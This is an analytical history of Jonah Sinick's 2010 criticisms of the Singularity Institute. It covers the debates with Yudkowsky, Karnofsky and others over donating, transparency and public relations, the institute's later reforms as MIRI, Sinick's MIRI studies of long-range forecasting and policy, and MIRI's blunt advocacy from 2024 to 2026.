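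Several commenters replied that Yudkowsky had been talking about rationality, not intelligence, and that a brilliant man with poor judgment outside his field illustrates the difference. Crowley added that XiXiDu had asked about who believed what, so it was fair to ask how well those people reasoned. The commenter jimmy agreed with Sinick that this was still an appeal to authority, but thought it a more relevant kind, because when nobody can prove the answer, people have to give some weight to others' judgment and should give more to those who weigh evidence well.

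Sinick replied that Grothendieck had been highly rational in pursuing mathematics, so rationality in one field may not carry over to another either. One example cannot show that it never does, so "no bearing" is too strong. jimmy suggested the better question of whether Yudkowsky had shown enough to be expected to succeed where most talented people fail. Good essays on quantum mechanics are some evidence of careful thinking, but they fall far short of a record of correct predictions about technology.

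Sinick was not quite consistent about authority himself. He wrote that neither Yudkowsky nor the mathematician Mikhail Gromov had supported his claims, so by default he took Gromov more seriously, partly because Gromov's work impressed him more. Gromov had warned that the Earth would run out of basic resources in about fifty years and hoped that better education would produce people able to solve the problem. Sinick also said that this comparison was beside the point and that the discussion should rest on evidence.

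Sinick ended the post more moderately than he began it. He thought there was too little information to rank the risks with any confidence, and that people should learn more about all of them before settling on one. In his view, SIAI could credibly claim, though not with confidence, that AI work was the best use of its resources. He thought it should avoid sounding surer than it was, since incredible claims put people off the subject. This was a criticism of SIAI's tone more than of its choice of work. An organisation can reasonably act on its best guess, and a group that already knew about AI would have had little reason to switch to asteroids just because the ranking was uncertain.

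### Withholding money until SIAI changed

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, Sinick had already advised donors to withhold their money from SIAI and tell it that they would fund it if and only if it required its staff to take great care to avoid claims that people find incredible. He thought at the time that a donation to SIAI did net harm, but his advice also applied to people who, like Shulman, thought it did some good.

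Sinick did not set this out as a calculation, but it is possible to reconstruct one. Let v be the value of a dollar to SIAI now, v′ its value after the reform, s its value if the donor spends it elsewhere, and q the chance that the pledge works. Withholding is better when

q·v′ + (1 − q)·s > v.

With v = 1, v′ = 2 and s = 0.5, the condition becomes 2q + 0.5(1 − q) > 1, so q must be greater than one third. If reform would raise the value of a dollar to only 1.1, q must be greater than five sixths. If a donation does harm now, as Sinick believed, v is negative, and withholding is better whatever the chance of reform, as long as the other uses of the money do no harm.

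The reconstruction leaves out that a reform would also make other donors' money more useful, which favours the pledge. It also leaves out that waiting does harm if the organisation loses good staff for lack of money. And one small donor had little chance of changing SIAI's behaviour, so the plan needed a group of donors acting together.

SIAI also had to believe the pledge. Yudkowsky expected that whatever SIAI did would "never be enough" for someone motivated to argue against it. Sinick replied that he would gladly donate, and encourage others to, if he saw a significant change and no better option had appeared. But he had not said exactly what SIAI would have to do, and a donor who leaves that open can always ask for more.

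### Judging a charity before it has results

In *Transparency and Accountability*, Sinick argued that charities lack the pressures that keep businesses useful. A business loses customers if its product doesn't work, but a charity's donors are not the people it is trying to help. Dario Amodei, a GiveWell donor who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had written that recipients have no direct way of telling donors whether a charity's work succeeds. Staff can also fool themselves, and Karnofsky had advised Sinick against jobs with little accountability because "you shouldn't trust yourself too much". Sinick reasoned that outsiders are harder to fool, so a charity should let them check its work. The problem is especially bad for a charity like SIAI, because most of the people it hopes to help have not yet been born.

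Sinick wanted SIAI to publish a page listing its mistakes, as GiveWell did. GiveWell also gave a star to charities that openly reported failures. He urged readers to ask GiveWell to evaluate existential risk charities, and Karnofsky (2011) interviewed SIAI's staff the following February. Meanwhile, donors could save in a donor-advised fund. Because they cannot take the money back, saving this way answers the suspicion that a critic just wants to keep it. One commenter added that a charity has more reason to meet a donor's conditions, such as providing information, when the donor gives a large sum at once. The fund they discussed required $5,000 to open, which put it out of reach for some readers.

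Yvain found most of the post vague. Its only concrete request was for the page of mistakes, which hardly any charity except GiveWell had. Anyone could already watch the Summit videos. SIAI could perhaps publish more financial records, but Yvain doubted that this was Sinick's real objection. A tuberculosis charity can measure how much disease it prevents per dollar, but SIAI was still doing basic research. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick quotes Yvain's comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose value nobody could have measured by counting destroyed cities while the work was under way.

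This is right about final results, but a research project can also have intermediate results. Manhattan Project physicists produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942, nearly three years before they tested a bomb. Sinick later said he should have answered Yvain's point in advance by citing Karnofsky's tentative list of questions for existential risk charities. At the time, he replied that SIAI had not made a compelling case for AI, had weak links to professional science and was much less open to criticism than GiveWell. He acknowledged that Vassar had corresponded with him at length, and that a staff member had thanked him for the first two posts and said SIAI planned to address them.

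Yvain conceded that SIAI looked like a bad bet if judged only by what charities of its type usually achieve. But he thought that reading the Sequences and knowing the staff gave people further evidence, and that preventing an apocalypse is worth considering even at a small probability.

Karnofsky disagreed with that last step in the comments on GiveWell's blog. He saw "an enormous gulf" between valuing a lower risk of extinction and concluding that existential risk charities are the best ones to support. He was not convinced that any project he had heard of would help more than ordinary good works, which also leave humanity better equipped for the future. The arguments for these projects also seemed to him equally persuasive regardless of the facts about each project and its staff.

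The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that small probabilities do not make a cause foolish. A voter in an American swing state may have about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. Beckstead thought paying for the same chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point could also be sensible. Karnofsky said he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure he trusted. Beckstead thought people can often be confident that a probability is above some low threshold even when they cannot say what it is, but Karnofsky could not comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any threshold. Beckstead's method is sound when there is some basis for the lower bound, and Sinick had asked SIAI to supply that basis.

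### "Assume the worst" and the tuberculosis charities

In the fourth post, Sinick wrote that donors should "assume the worst" about charities that are not transparent and accountable. Yudkowsky replied that this was irrational, because people should bet on what they expect and not on the worst case. He challenged Sinick to say what "the worst" was, give odds, and name a neutral party who could look over SIAI's finances and settle the bet. Such an audit could rule out fraud, but it could not show whether SIAI's research reduced existential risk. The tone of the reply also put off one monthly donor, who said it had done more to persuade them to stop giving than anything else they had read.

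In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick agreed that literally assuming the worst is irrational. He had meant that things are probably considerably worse than they look, an attitude he took from GiveWell's skeptical prior. He clarified that funding such a charity has a slight positive expected value, but far less than funding the best transparent and accountable charities. In the reconstruction above, this means that s is much larger than v, so a donor should withhold money even if SIAI will never change.

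The corrected version works only if there is a better charity to fund. In his original post, Sinick had named two, VillageReach and Stop TB, which he called better choices than SIAI even for donors who accept the astronomical waste argument. Yudkowsky mocked this as telling people who want to minimise existential risk to fight tuberculosis. A defender pointed out that Sinick had called these charities better than SIAI, not the best available. But Shulman also found the comparison "baffling", because someone who cares mainly about the far future would not normally choose between charities by how many people they cure today.

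Sinick did not explain his reasoning until October. He argued that supporting GiveWell's charities strengthens a culture of effective philanthropy, which will meaningfully lower existential risk in the long run. He admitted that readers could not have guessed this. His argument is open to the objection he made against SIAI, since it is a hopeful claim about the distant future that nobody had quantified or could easily check.

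One commenter proposed a more direct way to reward transparency. Sinick could put the money in a donor-advised fund and announce his conditions, instead of spending it in a field he considered less important. Sinick edited the post to recommend such a fund in place of the two charities. By then many readers had concluded that he favoured aid to poor countries over work on existential risk, and the edit did not change their minds.

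Airedale complained that Sinick had also ignored an obvious alternative, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied existential risks. She thought he had collected the best arguments against SIAI while leaving out its academic papers, the Summit and Yudkowsky's planned book. Sinick replied that he had focused on SIAI's faults to encourage it to improve. He had not yet investigated the Oxford institute, which looked highly credible to him, but he doubted that it could use more money. Airedale had heard informally that it could, for example to hire another researcher. If so, donors who shared Sinick's doubts about SIAI could give to the institute instead of waiting for a new charity.

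## What Sinick withdrew, and his later research for MIRI

On 1 October 2010, six weeks after the fourth post, Sinick published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, in which he listed eight mistakes he had made in the series, most of them in how he had presented his criticisms. He thought he should have waited until a week after the Summit to begin. He had criticised without praising, which led Airedale and others to think he had an agenda against the institute, although he believed that some of its work had probably lowered existential risk. He had criticised Yudkowsky personally before trying to make the point in general terms, like those a commenter called prase had used. He had given his most surprising opinions, such as the one-in-a-billion estimate and his remarks on tuberculosis charities, before explaining his reasoning.

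Sinick also admitted that his emotions had got the better of him. Most of the criticism of his first two posts had seemed groundless to him, and he wrongly assumed that the critics were arguing in bad faith. He wrote the last two posts before he had calmed down, and more to express himself than to change anything at SIAI. This is some reason to give the first two posts more weight, although the arguments in the last two could still be right.

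Only one of the eight mistakes led him to correct his facts. After the series, he talked at length with Carl Shulman and found he had held "crucial misconceptions" about what SIAI was doing. He had not known about some of its activities, which he now thought had significant positive expected value. He had also misread some of its policies in ways that made them look worse. He concluded he should have shown Shulman his drafts first. He did not name the activities or policies, so readers of the August posts cannot tell which passages he would have changed.

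He kept much of his original position. None of the eight mistakes concerns his argument that SIAI had not shown that AI deserved priority. He still thought that some things SIAI's staff had done were harmful on balance, and he still held GiveWell's skeptical prior. He also noted the irony that he had told SIAI to be more careful about public relations and then damaged his own credibility by not being careful enough himself. Readers who took him for an enemy of existential risk work became less willing to consider his other points, which is the effect he had described in the first post.

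### GiveWell's verdict on SIAI

In Karnofsky's interview of February 2011, SIAI's Jasen Murray and others put the institute's expenses at about $500,000 a year and its income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for more money, except possibly for better premises and for Vassar's idea of a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. An attempt to build a Friendly AI might later cost several million dollars a year. On this account, extra money would have had little immediate use in early 2011. That is a better argument for Sinick's advice to wait than most of those he made himself.

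Karnofsky told them he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that SIAI had the right team or approach. He thought that if its people had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into achievements outsiders would recognise, such as publications, patents or commercial products. SIAI was already trying to publish more, but its staff feared that releasing knowledge useful for AGI would help somebody build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested working in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation was less harmless than he assumed, because Google researchers working on it later developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

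Both sides rejected the argument that SIAI deserved money even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. Some of SIAI's defenders had come close to making that argument in their replies to Sinick, but SIAI's own staff did not rely on it.

Karnofsky published a much longer assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May 2012. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a design for a Friendly AI. He still gave it more than a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He also thought SIAI had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out the options and shows them to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, instead of acting on them. He expected the future to differ so much from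 SIAI's scenario that the institute's theory would probably be irrelevant.

He complained, among other things, that the organisation's arguments were weak, that it had few impressive endorsements, and that its achievements did not support its belief in its own superior rationality. He pointed out that the 2009 theft came to more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, partly because withholding it would give SIAI a reason to improve.

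This is very close to what Sinick had recommended in 2010. Karnofsky thanked him and eight others for feedback on a draft, but noted that they did not necessarily agree with him. The resemblance is poor evidence that Sinick influenced Karnofsky. Karnofsky's doubts about SIAI, which he had expressed on the GiveWell blog, predate Sinick's posts, and the two men shared GiveWell's standards.

### Reform at SIAI

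Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director since November 2011, also read the draft and largely accepted its criticism of the institute's past competence. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. SIAI, which had lacked a strategic plan and told the public very little about its work, now had a plan, monthly progress reports and a published list of the research problems it was working on. Three or four people now regularly checked its bank accounts. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. Newcomers who wanted the case for AI risk in plain language no longer had to read a million words of the Sequences or an academic chapter.

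These changes addressed much of what Sinick had complained about in his fourth post. Muehlhauser said they brought SIAI only up to a "basic" level. When he started there as an intern in April 2011, he was not alone in feeling uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. When he later phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from SIAI had ever asked for their advice. A new director has some incentive to make the past look bad, but these admissions are specific and suggest that Sinick was right to worry about how SIAI was run, even though he had found little concrete evidence.

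A colleague replied that none of this could have happened if every donor had waited for improvements before giving, which is a serious objection to Sinick's advice to withhold money. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of the changes had cost very little. The list of research problems took him 16 hours, and he said much of the rest came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. The colleague answered that hiring the people who made the changes had cost money. Both were partly right, since the reforms were cheap but SIAI made most of them only after it had paid for new managers. If donors had withheld money in 2010, SIAI might have made the reforms sooner, or it might have had nobody to carry them out.

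### Can anyone plan for AI decades ahead?

In June 2013 Muehlhauser assigned Sinick to make the strongest possible version of an objection to MIRI's mission. The objection came from a question by Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone should act on worries about AI when people knew so little about it. Aaronson turned out to think that AI was probably centuries away, and said his priorities would almost certainly change if he saw a significant chance of it within a few decades. Muehlhauser wanted a version that did not depend on such a late date: if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how can anyone know what to do about it now?

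Something done decades in advance might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If that usually happens, it counts against narrow projects such as Yudkowsky's mathematical research, and in favour of broad ones such as improving institutions or teaching people to reason better. Sinick's October 2010 argument for supporting GiveWell's charities had relied on this kind of broad approach. Karnofsky had also raised the problem with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to SIAI. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but conceded that nobody knew when anyone would need them, which Karnofsky said was exactly his issue.

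Sinick and Muehlhauser listed people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and used the prediction to guide their actions. Sinick looked into the cases and reported by email, and MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole exchange. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) therefore includes his first guesses as well as his conclusions.

He changed his mind most about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on what happens if population and the economy keep growing. On 17 June, before reading it, he wrote that its more extreme claims had never deserved much weight, and that it seemed to overlook that people can replace a scarce resource with another. Five days later he looked at the authors' credentials. None was older than about 31, two had not yet finished their doctorates, and only one, Donella Meadows, seemed to have a strong record. He concluded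 that the project had been very unlikely to succeed from the start. He also counted this against MIRI, whose team was young and inexperienced too, and considered the question settled.

Muehlhauser asked whether the book had been wrong and whether it had really missed the point about substitution. Without knowing that, he wrote, they could only guess how age and prestige affect forecasting. Sinick eventually read most of the book, and on 7 July he reported a very different impression. Its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. The book also discussed substitution at length. It argued that even with unlimited resources, exponential growth in use would cause exponential growth in pollution unless people curbed that pollution. It added that curbing pollution gets enormously expensive as the amount remaining approaches zero, so pollution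 could cause a collapse even if no resource ran out. Sinick now thought the book was careful, and that its critics and defenders had both misrepresented it.

The reversal also casts doubt on his reasoning in 2010, when he took Gromov more seriously than Yudkowsky partly because of Gromov's mathematics. In June 2013 he again judged a forecast by the forecasters' records, and when he checked, he found that this had misled him. But the book does little to answer the objection about AI. Nobody can yet test a claim about 2100, and the authors recommended no policies, so the case cannot show whether people can act well on a long-range forecast.

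The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius is a better test case. In 1896 he worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and scientists still used the same equation in 2013. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to be good for humanity. Most people ignored him, but if they had burned more coal to enjoy the benefits sooner, they would probably have done harm, even though he was right about the physics. This is the strongest support Sinick found for the objection. Someone could likewise be right that advanced AI is dangerous and choose a remedy that increases the danger.

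Sinick was harsher on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Wiener sought help from trade unions and reached the president of the United Automobile Workers in 1949. Sinick thought that Wiener had ignored how markets adjust and had hardly revised his views as evidence came in. He called Wiener a "hedgehog", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a forecaster who relies on one big idea. Sinick did little research for this verdict, working mainly from another writer's summary of Wiener's views and without having read Tetlock's book. Wiener had also warned in 1960 that machines might do unintended damage too quickly for people to stop them. This warning is much closer to MIRI's own concern, but Sinick found it too vague to assess.

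He set most of the other cases aside:

- **Reactor safety.** A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident came after about 500, though the study had not covered that type of reactor. Sinick thought the subject too specialised to say much about AI.
- **Leo Szilard's patent.** Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis. Sinick thought the danger had been too obvious for this to count as an impressive prediction.
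- **China's one-child policy.** Sinick could not tell whether it had done more good or harm, and doubted that more research would settle the matter.
- **The Ford Foundation in India.** The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that a think tank set up by the foundation seemed useless for ten years, then helped India recover from its 1991 financial crisis, a benefit worth trillions of dollars. This would have been a striking success for a broad approach, but Pritchett knew of no papers about it and Sinick could not confirm the story.

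MIRI published the findings after these few cases to get feedback, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick never looked into others on the list, such as efforts to deflect asteroids. Readers had also questioned the list itself when he announced the project on LessWrong that July, in a post also called *Can we know what to do about AI?*. One argued that people remember predictions that came true or had a large effect, so the share of successes on such a list means almost nothing. Sinick thought this was too strong and said he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures.

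### The 20-year condition

Another reader of the announcement said that the "fog of the future" kept them from taking MIRI more seriously. Even a convincing argument that its research could cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent would only "possibly" change their mind. A commenter showed how demanding this was by comparing it with asteroid tracking, which had cost about $100 million and had removed, at a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At that rate, removing a 9 percent risk would be worth $9 trillion.

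The reader said they had too little confidence that anything they did would affect AI risk in a known way. Sinick replied that this was close to his own position, but that he would change it if he learned of "a non-negligible chance of AGI within the next 20 years". So even while working for MIRI, he doubted that acting on AI risk was worthwhile, and his view still depended on timing, as it had in August 2010.

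Those 20 years end in 2033. In October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, estimated that AI could cause human extinction within a decade. MIRI wrote more mildly in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. MIRI is not a neutral judge, but Sinick asked only for a non-negligible chance, and by 2026 it is hard to argue that his condition has not been met. An early date also weakens the objection he was studying, because planning for the next few years is easier than planning for the 2060s, though it does not show which plan would work.

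### How policy-makers might handle AGI

If governments can be trusted to deal with AGI when it comes, private donors have less reason to fund work on it now. MIRI also had Sinick study this question, using the same method. For *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, he and Muehlhauser compared past events with AGI on six points. The threat from AGI may come at an unpredictable time, when the world has little experience of it. Dealing with it may require difficult international cooperation and a lot of careful preparation. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to get it right, and the outcome would affect the whole world.

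Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis similar enough to AI risk to be a little worrying. The crisis hurt a very wide range of people, including many in power, who still failed to prevent it. Some were overconfident and ignored unlikely disasters, and some risks were not any agency's responsibility. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the idea that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. He had read only one book on the crisis, by the economist Alan Blinder.

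The Cuban missile crisis may be more troubling, because the leaders involved had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war and still seemed to make many poor decisions. The ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer might be an encouraging case of governments acting surprisingly fast. Sinick had looked at both only briefly, and MIRI warned readers not to take his conclusion about Cuba too seriously. He thought climate change, solar storms and the eradication of smallpox were too different from AGI to help much.

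When MIRI posted the study on LessWrong, one reader argued that the invention of nuclear weapons was by far the best comparison. It came from new science, a state could pursue it in secret, and whoever succeeded first gained a very large advantage. Its history is also unusually well documented, so its absence from the study is hard to excuse. Another reader added a similarity that Sinick had missed. Before 2008, people were making money from the boom and did not want it to end, and the boom drew in technically skilled people who could have worked on reducing the risk.

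### The 2014 note and MIRI's bluntness since 2024

On 24 February 2014 Sinick added a note to the top of *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He wrote that he had later learned his picture of SIAI was "somewhat unrepresentative". He still considered his concerns legitimate, but thought they had mattered less than he believed in 2010, and that MIRI had changed so much that his criticisms no longer applied to it. He had conceded less in his October 2010 retrospective, where he still held that SIAI should take more care over public relations. The 2014 note gives no examples of what changed his mind. Working with Muehlhauser had presumably given him better information about MIRI, and perhaps some goodwill toward it.

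Ten years later, MIRI (2024) said in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably now take priority over research. That May, its communications manager explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than lose it by sounding weird. MIRI decided against this because it thought that other groups already offered a watered-down message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that nothing milder would persuade governments to take such drastic steps. It accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term.

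The advice MIRI turned down is much like what Sinick told SIAI in 2010. But his main example was a remark about Yudkowsky's own importance, and the claims MIRI now makes bluntly are about AI. MIRI also said that it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous and would like to find another spokesperson, which should help with Airedale's complaint that outsiders treated Yudkowsky and the institute as the same thing. However, MIRI has more to lose by putting people off than SIAI did, because it now needs legislators and the general public, whereas Yudkowsky said in 2010 that he wanted a few excellent allies.

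Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in this style, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that it had become an instant bestseller. Its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and a congressman held it up in the US Congress. The blunt message reached people far outside LessWrong, but how many others it put off is as unclear as it was in 2010. MIRI found the effect of its interviews and articles hard to measure.

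MIRI kept up the approach in 2026. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), its staff had appeared on Fox News and at a CNBC summit for chief executives. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans for a cinema advertisement and outdoor displays in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong member rcc doubted that the campaign would persuade newcomers, because its video claimed that superintelligence threatens everything people love but didn't define the term or give a reason. Sinick had likewise wanted SIAI to support controversial claims with abundant evidence. Another member thought the advertisement was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. If so, the public may no longer find MIRI's central claim as incredible as Sinick's acquaintances found Yudkowsky's in 2010, and stating it bluntly would do less damage.
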